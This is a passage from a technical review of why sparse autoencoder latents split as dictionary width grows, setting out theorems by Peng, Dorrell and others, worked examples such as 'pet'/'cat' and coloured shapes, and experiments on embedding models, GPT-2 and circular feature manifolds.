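Splitting usually involves a general feature (the parent) and its special cases (the children), such as "pet" and "cat". Such features violate the assumption that no atom always accompanies another, because the parent is active whenever a child is. Peng and colleagues proved a separate theorem for families with one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active at a time. A wide enough dictionary should have separate latents for the parent and each child.

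The theorem covers when these latents are active but not their directions, which are no longer unique. For a parent *p*, a child *c* and any number λ of at least zero,

$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\mathbf{a}_p)$$

Both sides give the same vector, with the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs.

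A negative λ would be a more serious problem. If parent and child always had equal strength, setting λ to −1 would make the parent latent inactive whenever the child was active, and the child's latent would contain the parent's direction as well as its own. This is feature absorption, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates with a case of equal strengths. Peng and colleagues rule it out by assuming that a child can be more strongly active than its parent. The parent latent would then need a negative value, but an autoencoder's latents cannot be negative. Their prediction that parents and children will appear side by side therefore depends on how strengths vary in real networks.

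### The molecular model

The theory still has to explain why general latents disappear. Peng and colleagues propose that a dictionary with too few latents, or too few active at once, contains *molecules*, latents whose directions combine several atoms. Their example is a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", with perpendicular directions. A text about a cat has equal amounts of "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog has equal amounts of "pet" and "dog".

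If the dictionary has one latent for the family, its best direction is two parts "pet", one part "cat" and one part "dog". The latent is active on both texts, so it looks like a general "pet" latent. It reconstructs each text as "pet" plus half of "cat" and half of "dog", which leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained.

With two latents, the best directions are "pet" plus "cat" and "pet" plus "dog". Each text then needs only one latent for an exact reconstruction. But no latent is now active on both texts, so the general feature seems to have split. With three latents, the dictionary can have one each for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and the "pet" latent is again active on both texts.

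The third latent does not improve anything in this example, because two latents already give exact reconstructions with only one active at a time. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) similarly proves, for two latents, that when reconstructions are equally good, both the L1 penalty and the TopK limit favour split or absorbed latents over separate ones. Separate latents therefore need some other advantage, which variation in strength can provide. For example, a text with "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at 0.2 has a squared length of 1.04. The "pet" plus "cat" latent on its own leaves 0.32 of this unexplained, whereas separate latents leave nothing. But the dictionary can use the separate latents only if it allows two latents to be active for the family.

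The same reasoning suggests another explanation for the three base64 latents at width 4,096. Each could be a molecule that combines a general base64 atom with a more specific one for letters, digits or encoded text. If so, a wider dictionary with enough active latents should again have a general base64 latent, alongside the specific ones. The 2023 conjecture gives no reason to expect the general latent to return.

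Molecules may also explain why some latents respond to loosely related subjects. A latent in one dictionary of width 4,096 was active on texts about transforming things and on the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, which concerns the Transformers films and toys. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction as a combination of 17 latents from a dictionary of width 131,072. Latents for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers were among the largest contributors.

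### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two *embedding models*, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million such vectors, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The autoencoders had 32 active latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 at larger widths up to 32,768, and 128 at the two largest. Peng and colleagues did not test the inner layers of language models, where researchers first saw splitting, and left that to future work.

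The recovery principle implies that many latents of a narrow dictionary should have counterparts in every wider one. The researchers paired latents one to one if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a partner in all five wider dictionaries. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons.

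Some of the turnover has little to do with width. When Peng and colleagues trained a second Gemini dictionary of width 32,768 from a different random starting point, only 54.5% of the directions matched, not much more than the 48.5% that persisted in both wider dictionaries.

A threshold of 0.7 is lenient enough to count some split latents as persistent. In the pet example, the cosine between the single family latent and the "pet" plus "cat" latent is 0.87, so the family latent would pass even though it had split in two. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Comparing activity is a useful check because, by their formula, a latent that splits into equal parts has a similarity of 0.71 to each of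 two parts and 0.58 to each of three. Peng and colleagues used a closely related measure with the same threshold, and 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 still persisted. Most of the persistence is therefore probably real, though this check would also miss some two-way splits.

It is unclear how strongly this supports the theory. The theorem gives a minimum that depends on unknown constants, so it does not predict 70% or any other figure. The shared objective and shared data might also produce the agreement, a concern raised in the previous section.

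Training on different data removes part of that worry. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on five collections of text, including one from datasets based on Wikipedia and one from datasets that do not use it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another. Directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in almost none. Similar data alone do not explain the agreement between the autoencoders. But PCA is a weak comparison because its directions are highly sensitive to the data, and all the autoencoders shared the same objective. Agreement between the two embedding models was more limited. At width 131,072, about 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a counterpart with similar activity in the other model.

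To test whether lost parents return, the researchers used families with known members: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent that best identified its members in one part of the data and scored it on the rest. At every level of each family, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. The widest Gemini dictionary had many general latents alongside specific ones, such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns".

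For words beginning with "a", the parent disappears and then comes back. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best Gemini latent for "a".

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, other latents covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions included a substantial amount of the "a" direction, as the molecular model predicts. But other dictionaries have shown the opposite trend. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites experiments in which absorption increased with width and sparsity, up to an average rate of about 0.35.

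The widest dictionary in the table also allowed four times as many active latents as the others, so its width may not be the reason the parent returned. Peng and colleagues checked this by allowing 128 active latents in narrower dictionaries too, and the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. They take the San Francisco latents that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet to be molecules, and suspect the same cause. Retraining the Sonnet dictionaries with a weaker sparsity penalty would test this.

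This finding partly supports the atomic view, since a general feature present at every width looks more like a lasting part of the model than one that appears only at some widths. But it also weakens the claim that width explains splitting. If a researcher can make a feature split by changing the limit on active latents, the split reflects that limit at least as much as it reflects the network.

A higher limit does not improve every result either. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at width 4,096, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Some of the wider dictionaries still allowed only 64, and this mismatch may account for part of the drop. The researchers interpreted the result as supporting the common practice of raising the limit along with the width. But their theorem assumes the same limit, *K*, at every width, and does not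 explain why narrow dictionaries should do better with a lower one.

The tests also cannot show that the widest dictionary contains atoms. Peng and colleagues used its latents as stand-ins for atoms in the molecular analysis, so each one counts as a single atom by definition. They had no wider dictionary in which to look for these latents. In a dictionary with a million latents, they might remain intact, or many of them might turn out to be molecules too.

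## The view that splitting is produced by the fitting objective

Peng and colleagues made a feature split and then undid the split by changing only how many latents a dictionary could use at once. Other researchers had already traced splitting to the training objective, which favours a dictionary that gives common combinations of features their own latents.

### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues use an example to show how a wider dictionary can match a network's features less closely. Suppose the network represents coloured shapes using three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, the dictionary can instead have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct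 every input equally well, but the one with nine latents has a lower sparsity penalty.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions **u** and **v**, each of length 1, so that the activation vector for a blue square is **u** + **v**. With separate latents, each has an activity of 1 and the total is 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal needs an activity equal to the length of the vector:

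$$\|\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}\| = \sqrt{1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

The combined latent therefore cuts the L1 penalty by 29% without reducing accuracy. Under a TopK limit, it also frees a place for another latent.

Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) uses this reasoning to reinterpret the latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found. The network might have one feature for the word "the", another for mathematical prose, and others for topology and abstract algebra. A narrow dictionary would have room for the common combination of "the" and mathematics. A wider one could add the rarer combinations with topology and with algebra, which would look as if the first latent had split. Till also notes that if two features often occur together and a third is rare, the objective may favour a latent for the common pair over one for the rare feature. Even a wider dictionary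 can then lack the rare feature, because the pair may occur in many proportions and each can take up another latent.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on a network with features chosen in advance. The features came in two pairs, and every input contained one from each pair. The network stored them in two dimensions, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions. Autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned combinations of one feature from each pair, whatever the learning rate or the strength of the penalty.

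A reader replied that the autoencoders were right, because in the first version of the experiment the two features in an input always had equal strength. Every activation vector therefore lay on a diagonal of a square, and the diagonals were the natural description of the data. Anders accepted the criticism. The second version is more informative because the two strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders found the combinations even more consistently. The penalty can explain this too, since latents along the diagonals have lower total activity on average. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1 for four latents along the original directions and about 0.94 for four along the diagonals. Peng and colleagues rely on varying strengths to keep general latents separate, but varying them does not always have that effect.

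In a third version, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, and some autoencoders still learned combinations. For a dictionary of four latents, the same calculation now gives a penalty of about 0.63 for the original directions and about 0.77 for the diagonals. At least in a dictionary of that size, then, these autoencoders learned combinations because training failed to find the solution with the lower penalty, not because the objective favored them.

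The advantage of giving combinations their own latents also shrinks as the number of combinations grows. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, a dictionary needs 200 latents to list them separately and 10,000 to list every pair. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the original features in such cases, as long as no particular pair was very common.

### Nested latents

The composition argument compares two complete dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked more generally which latents can appear together in any dictionary whose score on the objective no small change could improve. He assumed nothing about how the data arose. His objective is the usual sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty, with nonnegative activities, and he gave each input its optimal activities instead of those an encoder would compute.

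Consider a "dog" latent *p* and a "labrador" latent *c* that is active only when "dog" is. Their directions **a**ₚ and **a**꜀ have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. Now lower the activity of "dog" by a small multiple ε of the activity of "labrador", and add the same multiple of the dog direction to the labrador direction:

$$(z_p-\varepsilon z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c(\mathbf{a}_c+\varepsilon\,\mathbf{a}_p) = z_p\mathbf{a}_p+z_c\mathbf{a}_c$$

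The reconstruction does not change. The penalty on "dog" falls by ε*z*꜀. The labrador direction is longer by about ε cos θ, so the penalty on "labrador" rises by about ε*z*꜀ cos θ. The total penalty falls unless cos θ is 1, which would make the two latents identical. If the directions are perpendicular and both activities are 1, moving a tenth of the dog direction into the labrador direction reduces the penalty from 2 to about 1.9. Moving all of it reduces the penalty to √2, and "dog" no longer activates on labradors, which is feature absorption.

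The change is harder to make if "labrador" is sometimes active without "dog", because the activity of "dog" would have to become negative there. The dictionary can avoid this only by raising the activity of "dog" on every input and correcting for it in the constant offset, and that has a cost. For a pair of latents that are sometimes both off, Dorrell's condition for stability then becomes

$$1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest } z_c \text{ while } z_p=0}{\text{average } z_c \text{ over all inputs}}$$

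The right-hand side is zero for strictly nested latents, so no optimal dictionary can contain both. Splitting avoids the nesting by replacing "dog" with separate latents for the breeds, which are never active together. Mutually exclusive categories easily meet the condition, as do rare features that occur independently.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. A network could have a general base64 feature and three special cases of it, and an optimal dictionary still could not represent all four in their nested form. The general feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the network lacks it.

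But the condition rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose that "labrador" is active on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1, and that its direction is perpendicular to that of "dog". Its average activity is 0.01, so a single input on which it has an activity of 0.01 while "dog" is off is enough to satisfy the inequality. A "dog" latent that is active for nearly every labrador can therefore be stable. This leaves room for the general latents that Peng and colleagues found in their widest dictionaries, most of which covered almost all of their special cases. (Their autoencoders also used a TopK limit, which Dorrell's theorem does not cover.)

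The features a dictionary leaves out can also affect the directions of its latents. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". Because labradors are always dogs, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the network keeps the two directions perpendicular. The "dog" latent may then point in a different direction from the network's "dog" feature.

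### One latent for every ray

Dorrell, building on earlier mathematical work by Bach and colleagues, argues that under the L1 objective, a dictionary of unlimited width does not give the ideal list that Bricken and colleagues hoped for. When two latents with different directions are active on one input, a single latent in the direction of the activation vector could reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has at most one active latent per input.

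Two inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same *ray*, a straight line outward from the dictionary's constant offset **b**. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only the four latents along the cross's arms became active. Activation vectors from a language model are less orderly. If almost every one has its own ray, splitting continues almost to one latent per data point, the extreme that Sharkey and colleagues warned about.

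The penalty also sets a point at which adding latents stops helping. An input closer to **b** than λ needs no latent, because encoding it would cost more than it saves. More generally, a locally optimal dictionary cannot be improved by any further latent if

$$\max_i \|\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\| \le \lambda$$

that is, if no input has a reconstruction error greater than λ. The dictionary is then also the best possible at any width. The stopping point depends on the penalty and on the worst-reconstructed input, and neither has to do with how many features the network has. In the GPT-2 dictionary that Dorrell tested, λ was about 2.3 for a typical token, while the errors had a standard deviation of about 3 along their main directions. Some errors must have been larger than λ, so a width of 24,576 was probably still short of the stopping point.

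Dorrell's theorem does not contradict Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because it concerns a finite set of training data, which never meets their richness condition. Which theorem is the better guide depends on whether a dictionary is so small relative to the variety of its data that it must reuse its latents.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell checked whether real autoencoders obey these conditions. He used a dictionary of 24,576 latents that other researchers had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from OpenWebText. On about 65,000 tokens of similar text, he tested every pair among some 3,700 of the more active latents, about 14 million pairs, and found no violations. With a lower threshold for activity, he tested 77 million pairs and again found none.

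He then applied the same dictionary to activation vectors it had not been trained on. Layers 7 and 9, next to the original layer, still had no violating pairs. Layer 6 had 22 and layer 4 had 146, but layer 10 had only 3, and there the dictionary no longer reconstructed the activations at all. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some.

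The French case shows how a violation comes about. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it was active so widely that it covered every token where certain grammatical latents were active, which made them its special cases. On English text the same grammatical latents were nearly always active without it (one of them on 2,115 of 2,129 occasions), so the hierarchy came from applying the dictionary to the wrong data.

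These results are good evidence that the conditions describe trained autoencoders and not only ideal ones, and they provide an easy way to detect when a dictionary no longer suits its data. They are weaker evidence about the origin of splitting. A pair can pass because of a single token, so 77 million passes are less impressive than they sound. The tests also compare latents only with the objective, not with the network's computation, so the results would have been the same if every split latent had matched a real feature.

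Dorrell acknowledges that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them all and still not be optimal. He derived them for dictionary learning in general, not for any particular encoder, and tested them only on pairs and some larger sets of latents. He also considers it unclear whether superposition and linear features accurately describe how networks represent information.

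### A network that draws animals

The composition argument and Dorrell's theorems concern the penalty. A well-known thought experiment raises the separate problem that latents may describe patterns in the data that the network does not use as units.

Suppose a network draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to determine what shapes to draw. A researcher who trains a sparse dictionary on the later layers, using requests for thousands of animals, will probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". With a wider dictionary, she may also find "fat giraffe". But nothing in the later layers uses the category "giraffe". By setting the fifty numbers to suitable values by hand, she could make the network draw a unicorn even if its training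 data contained none, which the list of animal latents would not have led her to expect.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, describes the general problem as finding features of the activations instead of features of the model. In one of its examples, the activations lie along a curve, and a dictionary of 500 latents divides the curve into tiny segments, although the model may divide it differently.

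Researchers can test a latent by changing its value and seeing whether the output changes accordingly, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge. A successful test shows that the latent's direction affects the output, but not that the network's later layers use it as a single variable. The "giraffe" latent would pass, for example, because adding its direction to the activations would set furriness, size and tail length to values typical of giraffes, and the network would draw a giraffe. To find out whether the later layers do use the direction as a single variable, the researcher would have to change furriness alone and see whether the drawing changes in a regular way.

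Another reply is that language models, unlike the drawing network, perform a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. A dictionary that has to cover Latin grammar, computer code and political opinion may not have room for a thousand animal latents, so it may do better with fifty that are active together. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries of moderate width, but a much weaker defence of very wide ones, because their extra room would allow "fat giraffe" to appear.

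Networks with random weights provide a partial test, since they have learned nothing and any structure in their activations must come from the data or the architecture. In an informal experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and on a copy with randomised weights. The latents from the copy looked much worse. Most had no obvious pattern, and the best responded to single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports a less clear difference under automated scoring, perhaps because latents for single tokens are so easy to describe. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence of something the network has learned. Even a clear difference between trained and random networks would not solve the giraffe problem, because the drawing network is trained.

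### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the hope for wider dictionaries depends on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If both are true, a long enough list of features completely describes the network. A person can reject the strong feature hypothesis and still accept the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

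One doubt is about what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but it could be a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" seems no less simple than "dog". If there is no fact about which concepts are simple, we should not expect a dictionary to stop splitting at the simple ones.

A direction can also have a clear role without having a meaning of this kind. For example, a network might keep a counter, as a program does when it repeats an operation. The counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate it could easily dismiss or misdescribe it. The texts that most strongly activate some latents suggest a narrow meaning, but in a particular computation those latents only indicate whether a noun is singular or plural.

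The most far-reaching doubt is that some of a network's knowledge may not be explicitly represented anywhere in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave. A chess player may always move knights correctly without consulting any inner statement of the rule. On the strong hypothesis, a wider dictionary must contain latents for the London boroughs that have none in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. If some of the model's knowledge of London is tacit, those latents may not exist.

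These arguments show that the strong hypothesis is an additional assumption, but they do not show that it is false. They are also no objection to research that aims to find some important features rather than a complete list.

### Poor instruments or no features

Instrumentalists conclude from this that asking which dictionary is correct is a mistake. Others conclude that networks have a definite structure but that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for finding it. Leask and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They suggest looking for other methods as an alternative to choosing a width for the task, and they say they are uncertain whether a unique set of units exists.

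The evidence in this section supports neither realism nor instrumentalism on its own. If the objective would produce a split whether or not the network had the finer features, the split is almost no evidence that they are present or absent. An instrumentalist still has to argue that no method could do better, and a realist needs evidence from outside the dictionary, such as the tokenizer evidence for the digit latent.

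The same point challenges perspectival realism. Its defenders can treat the objective as part of the vantage point, along with width and data. But changing a map's scale changes which streets appear without creating any. In the drawing network, the objective determines whether the result is a list of animals or of properties, and the later layers compute only with the properties. A perspectival realist can answer that giraffes do form a real cluster in the activations, but she then has to accept that the cluster may reflect the requests people made and not how the network draws.

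Dorrell favours looking for better tools, with assumptions closer to how networks work. Changing the objective has not been a simple fix so far. Till proposed adding a penalty for latents whose directions are not perpendicular, which would discourage clusters like those for "the". A reader tried a version of this on a dictionary of 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. The penalty did not help in the toy network of Anders and colleagues, because the diagonal directions were as perpendicular as the original ones.

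*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses latents that measure second-order patterns, which involve products of activation values. Its penalty depends on how concentrated a latent's activity is across inputs, not on how large it is, so the arithmetic of 2 and √2 no longer applies. A latent that is active at constant strength on a share *p* of a large sample scores about √*p*, and lower scores are better. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, each of the six colour and shape latents scores 0.58, for a total of 3.46, and each of the nine combination latents scores 0.33, for a total of 3. The penalty by itself would therefore still favour the nine combination latents.

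## Whether splitting ends at some width

If a finite list of atomic features underlies a network's activations, splitting should stop once a dictionary has room for all of them. But Dorrell proved that the best dictionary of unlimited width has at most one active latent per input, so splitting could continue until almost every activation vector had its own latent. This result and the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Whether splitting ends in practice depends on which assumptions fit the dictionaries researchers train.

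### Two theorems about different data

If two of a network's atoms have perpendicular directions and their strengths vary independently, the activation vectors for inputs on which only these two are active fill a quarter of a plane. One dictionary could have a latent for each atom and use both on every such input. Another could have a latent for every such input in the training set, pointing in the direction of that input's activation vector, and use one at a time.

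On a training set of a million such inputs, both dictionaries are exact. An L1 penalty favours the one with a million latents, because each input then needs less total activity. But a million lines do not fill a quarter of a plane, so a new input would almost certainly fall between them, and no single latent could reconstruct it exactly. Dorrell considers only a finite training set, which a finite set of lines can always cover, whereas Peng and colleagues require exact reconstruction of every vector the network can produce, and their richness condition rules out covering those vectors with finitely many lines.

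The two objectives also differ in when adding latents stops helping. Under a fixed limit of two active latents, the two-latent dictionary already has no error, so extra latents can't improve it. An L1 penalty, however, keeps falling as latents merge.

Peng and colleagues also limit how closely latents can crowd together. Applying their inequality to two latents with directions **b**₁ and **b**₂, and coefficients 1 and −1, gives

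$$\|\mathbf{b}_1-\mathbf{b}_2\| \ge \gamma\sqrt{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \cos(\mathbf{b}_1,\mathbf{b}_2) \le 1-\gamma^2$$

If γ is 0.1, any two latents must be at least 8 degrees apart, so only 12 fit in a quarter of a plane. Dorrell sets no such limit, so his latents can be as close together as the data points.

Trained dictionaries fit neither set of assumptions well. They are far too small to give each input its own latent. The widest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had one latent for about every 61,000 activation vectors in its training data. Dorrell showed that dictionary learning on *N* data points becomes convex at a width of *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which means that every local optimum is the best overall. For Bricken and colleagues' eight billion vectors, that width is about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. Dictionaries are also generally too small to give each combination of features its own latent.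 A network with 1,000 atoms and 32 active at a time has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, so a dictionary has to reuse its latents, as Peng and colleagues expect.

However, trained dictionaries are never exact, and standard training does not keep latents a minimum angle apart. Families of related features also lack the variety that richness requires, so a wide dictionary can easily have a latent for each of their few common combinations. Splitting could therefore end early for unrelated features and continue for closely related ones.

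### Parents and children in one dictionary

The theorems about families of features seem to conflict more directly. Peng and colleagues proved that a wide enough dictionary has latents for a parent feature and each of its children, but Dorrell proved that no optimal dictionary contains a strictly nested pair, in which the child is never active without the parent.

Both arguments turn on the same rearrangement, which moves a share ε of the parent's direction into the child's latent. Because activities cannot be negative, the share has an upper limit:

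$$\varepsilon \le \min_{\text{inputs with } z_c>0} \frac{z_p}{z_c}$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the activities of parent and child. With a fixed limit on the number of active latents, the rearrangement helps only if it makes the parent inactive, whereas under an L1 penalty any positive share helps. Peng and colleagues assume that the parent can be arbitrarily weak compared with the child, so the upper limit on the share is zero. Dorrell's dataset is finite, so there is always a case where the parent is weakest relative to the child. Some positive share is therefore possible, and the strictly nested pair is not optimal.

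The practical difference may be small. Suppose the parent is never weaker than 2% of the child's strength. Then only 2% of the parent's direction can move before the parent's latent becomes inactive on the weakest input. At that point the child is sometimes active without the parent, so the pair is no longer strictly nested and can meet Dorrell's condition for stability. The child's latent is slightly tilted, and the parent's has one gap. A dictionary might also move a larger share if this caused only small errors on a few inputs, so the effect depends on how often the parent is weak.

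Simulations by Peng and colleagues support coexistence when strengths vary freely. They generated data from 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and trained TopK autoencoders of several widths. At each width, 91.9% to 99.1% of latents had a counterpart with similar activity in every wider dictionary. Directions were less stable, with 61.5% persisting from width 128 and 91.8% from width 2,048, as expected, because the rearrangement changes directions more easily than activity. They also found 114,762 pairs of latents that behaved like parent and child in their widest dictionary for the Gemini embedding model. All these dictionaries used a TopK limit, so the results don't show how an L1 penalty would affect the same families.

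The encoder can also stop a child from splitting off. Each latent of a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out what such boundaries can separate. If the activation vectors for labradors are surrounded by those for other dogs, no single latent can be active on labradors alone, at any width. Several latents might still pick out labradors jointly, if labradors are the only dogs on which all of them are active. If other dogs are scattered among the labradors, this is impossible too. These limits do not directly apply to TopK autoencoders, where whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents.

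### How many directions cover a circle

The shape of the feature also affects whether splitting ends. Dorrell proved that when data vary along a single line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents, no matter how many latents are available, with one for each direction away from the offset. A circle around the offset has infinitely many such directions.

Some features of language models look circular. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found rings for the days of the week and the months of the year in layer 8 of Mistral-7B, an open language model. When they moved an activation vector around a ring, the model's predictions of day or month names changed. Researchers call a feature like this *multi-dimensional* because it spans a plane or a larger subspace. They often call the curve or surface it forms a *manifold*.

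Suppose that the vectors for the time of year all have length 1 and are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. A dictionary has *n* evenly spaced latents for them. If only one latent can be active, a vector's angle to the nearest latent is at most φ = 180°/*n*, so covering the circle to within an angle φ takes

$$n = \frac{180^\circ}{\varphi}$$

latents. Halving the tolerance doubles the number. With φ in radians, the average share of squared length left unexplained is ½ − sin 2φ/(4φ), or about φ²/3 for small angles.

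If two neighbouring latents can be active together, three latents are enough to reconstruct every vector exactly. More latents cannot improve the reconstruction, but they reduce the average total activity, which is tan φ/φ.

| Latents | Largest angle to the nearest latent | Squared length unexplained with one active | Total activity with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 29% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 30° | 8.7% | 1.10 |
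| 12 | 15° | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 36 | 5° | 0.25% | 1.003 |
| 180 | 1° | 0.01% | 1.0001 |

If only one latent is active at a time, further splitting keeps improving accuracy. If two are active, further splitting still lowers the L1 penalty, though by less and less, while under a TopK limit there is no benefit to splitting beyond three latents. With 36 latents, neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.985, so a researcher using the common threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same feature.

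Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this. Consider a feature that occupies *d* dimensions, with vectors of length *t*, and a dictionary that can use at most *k* latents for it. If *k* is less than *d*, the number of directions needed to keep every error below ε is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where the constant *C* does not depend on ε. For the circle, *d* is 2 and *k* is 1, so the exponent is 1, in agreement with the table. For a feature in 16 dimensions with one active latent, the exponent is 15, and halving the tolerance multiplies this minimum by about 33,000. With eight active latents the exponent is only 1. Once *k* reaches *d*, the need to split disappears, because *d* directions reconstruct everything exactly. (This count allows negative activities. Without them a dictionary needs at least one more direction, which is why the circle takes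 three.) The proof requires the feature's values to fill at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A thin curve winding through 16 dimensions does not do so, and might need far fewer directions.

They also proved that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when the existing ones are sufficient. The penalty makes every active latent respond too weakly, which leaves an error of λ along each axis. In a plane, these errors combine into an error of λ√2 along the diagonal. Adding a latent lowers the total loss when the error along its direction exceeds λ, as it does on the diagonal.

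Dalili and Mahdavi point out that neither proof shows that TopK training must break up a feature. But in their experiment with a synthetic circle, autoencoders with four active latents gave different latents to different stretches of the circle, although two would have been enough. Training can therefore split a feature even when neither accuracy nor a penalty requires it. In another experiment, when they reduced the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

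### What extra width pays for

A dictionary may use many latents to cover a single manifold, such as a curve or surface, and so contain far fewer distinct features than its width suggests. This is Dalili and Mahdavi's summary of the analysis in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025).

A rough calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that the *i*-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/*i*², and that the squared error on a feature with *n* latents falls as *n* to the power −β. The lowest total error then comes from giving the *i*-th feature latents in proportion to

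$$i^{-2/(1+\beta)}$$

until the share falls below one latent. For circles with one active latent, β is 2. A dictionary of width 131,072 would cover about 45,000 circles and spend about 1,300 latents on the most common one. For features that fill a sphere in five dimensions, β is only ½. The same dictionary would cover about 2,800 features, and the most common would take nearly 30% of the latents.

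In such a case, a researcher who doubles the width mostly gets finer pieces of features she already had. If the network's features were surfaces, she could see splitting at every width she is able to train, even if the network had a short and definite list of features.

### A real curve in an arbitrary number of pieces

The circle is the best case for perspectival realism. Intervention experiments suggest that the curve affects the model's behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curves for days, temperature, age and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, another open model. Moving activations from the average vector for Wednesday towards the one for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers. But nothing about a circle favours 12 pieces over 36, or a border at one point over another. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that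 this partly explains why autoencoders with different random starting points learn different latents, since each may divide the same curve in an equally valid way.

A narrow and a wide dictionary can then differ in every latent and both be accurate. In the base64 case, by contrast, at least one of the finer latents matched a distinction that the tokenizer made independently of any dictionary.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of this research took place, compares latents to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. In its temperature example, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each label is right about its own part of the curve. But the storyteller can see the whole elephant, and a realist about features can argue that we can likewise see the whole circle. On this view, perspectival realism is right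 only about latents, because the circle is the network's true feature and belongs on the list once, while its pieces are by-products of describing curves with straight lines.

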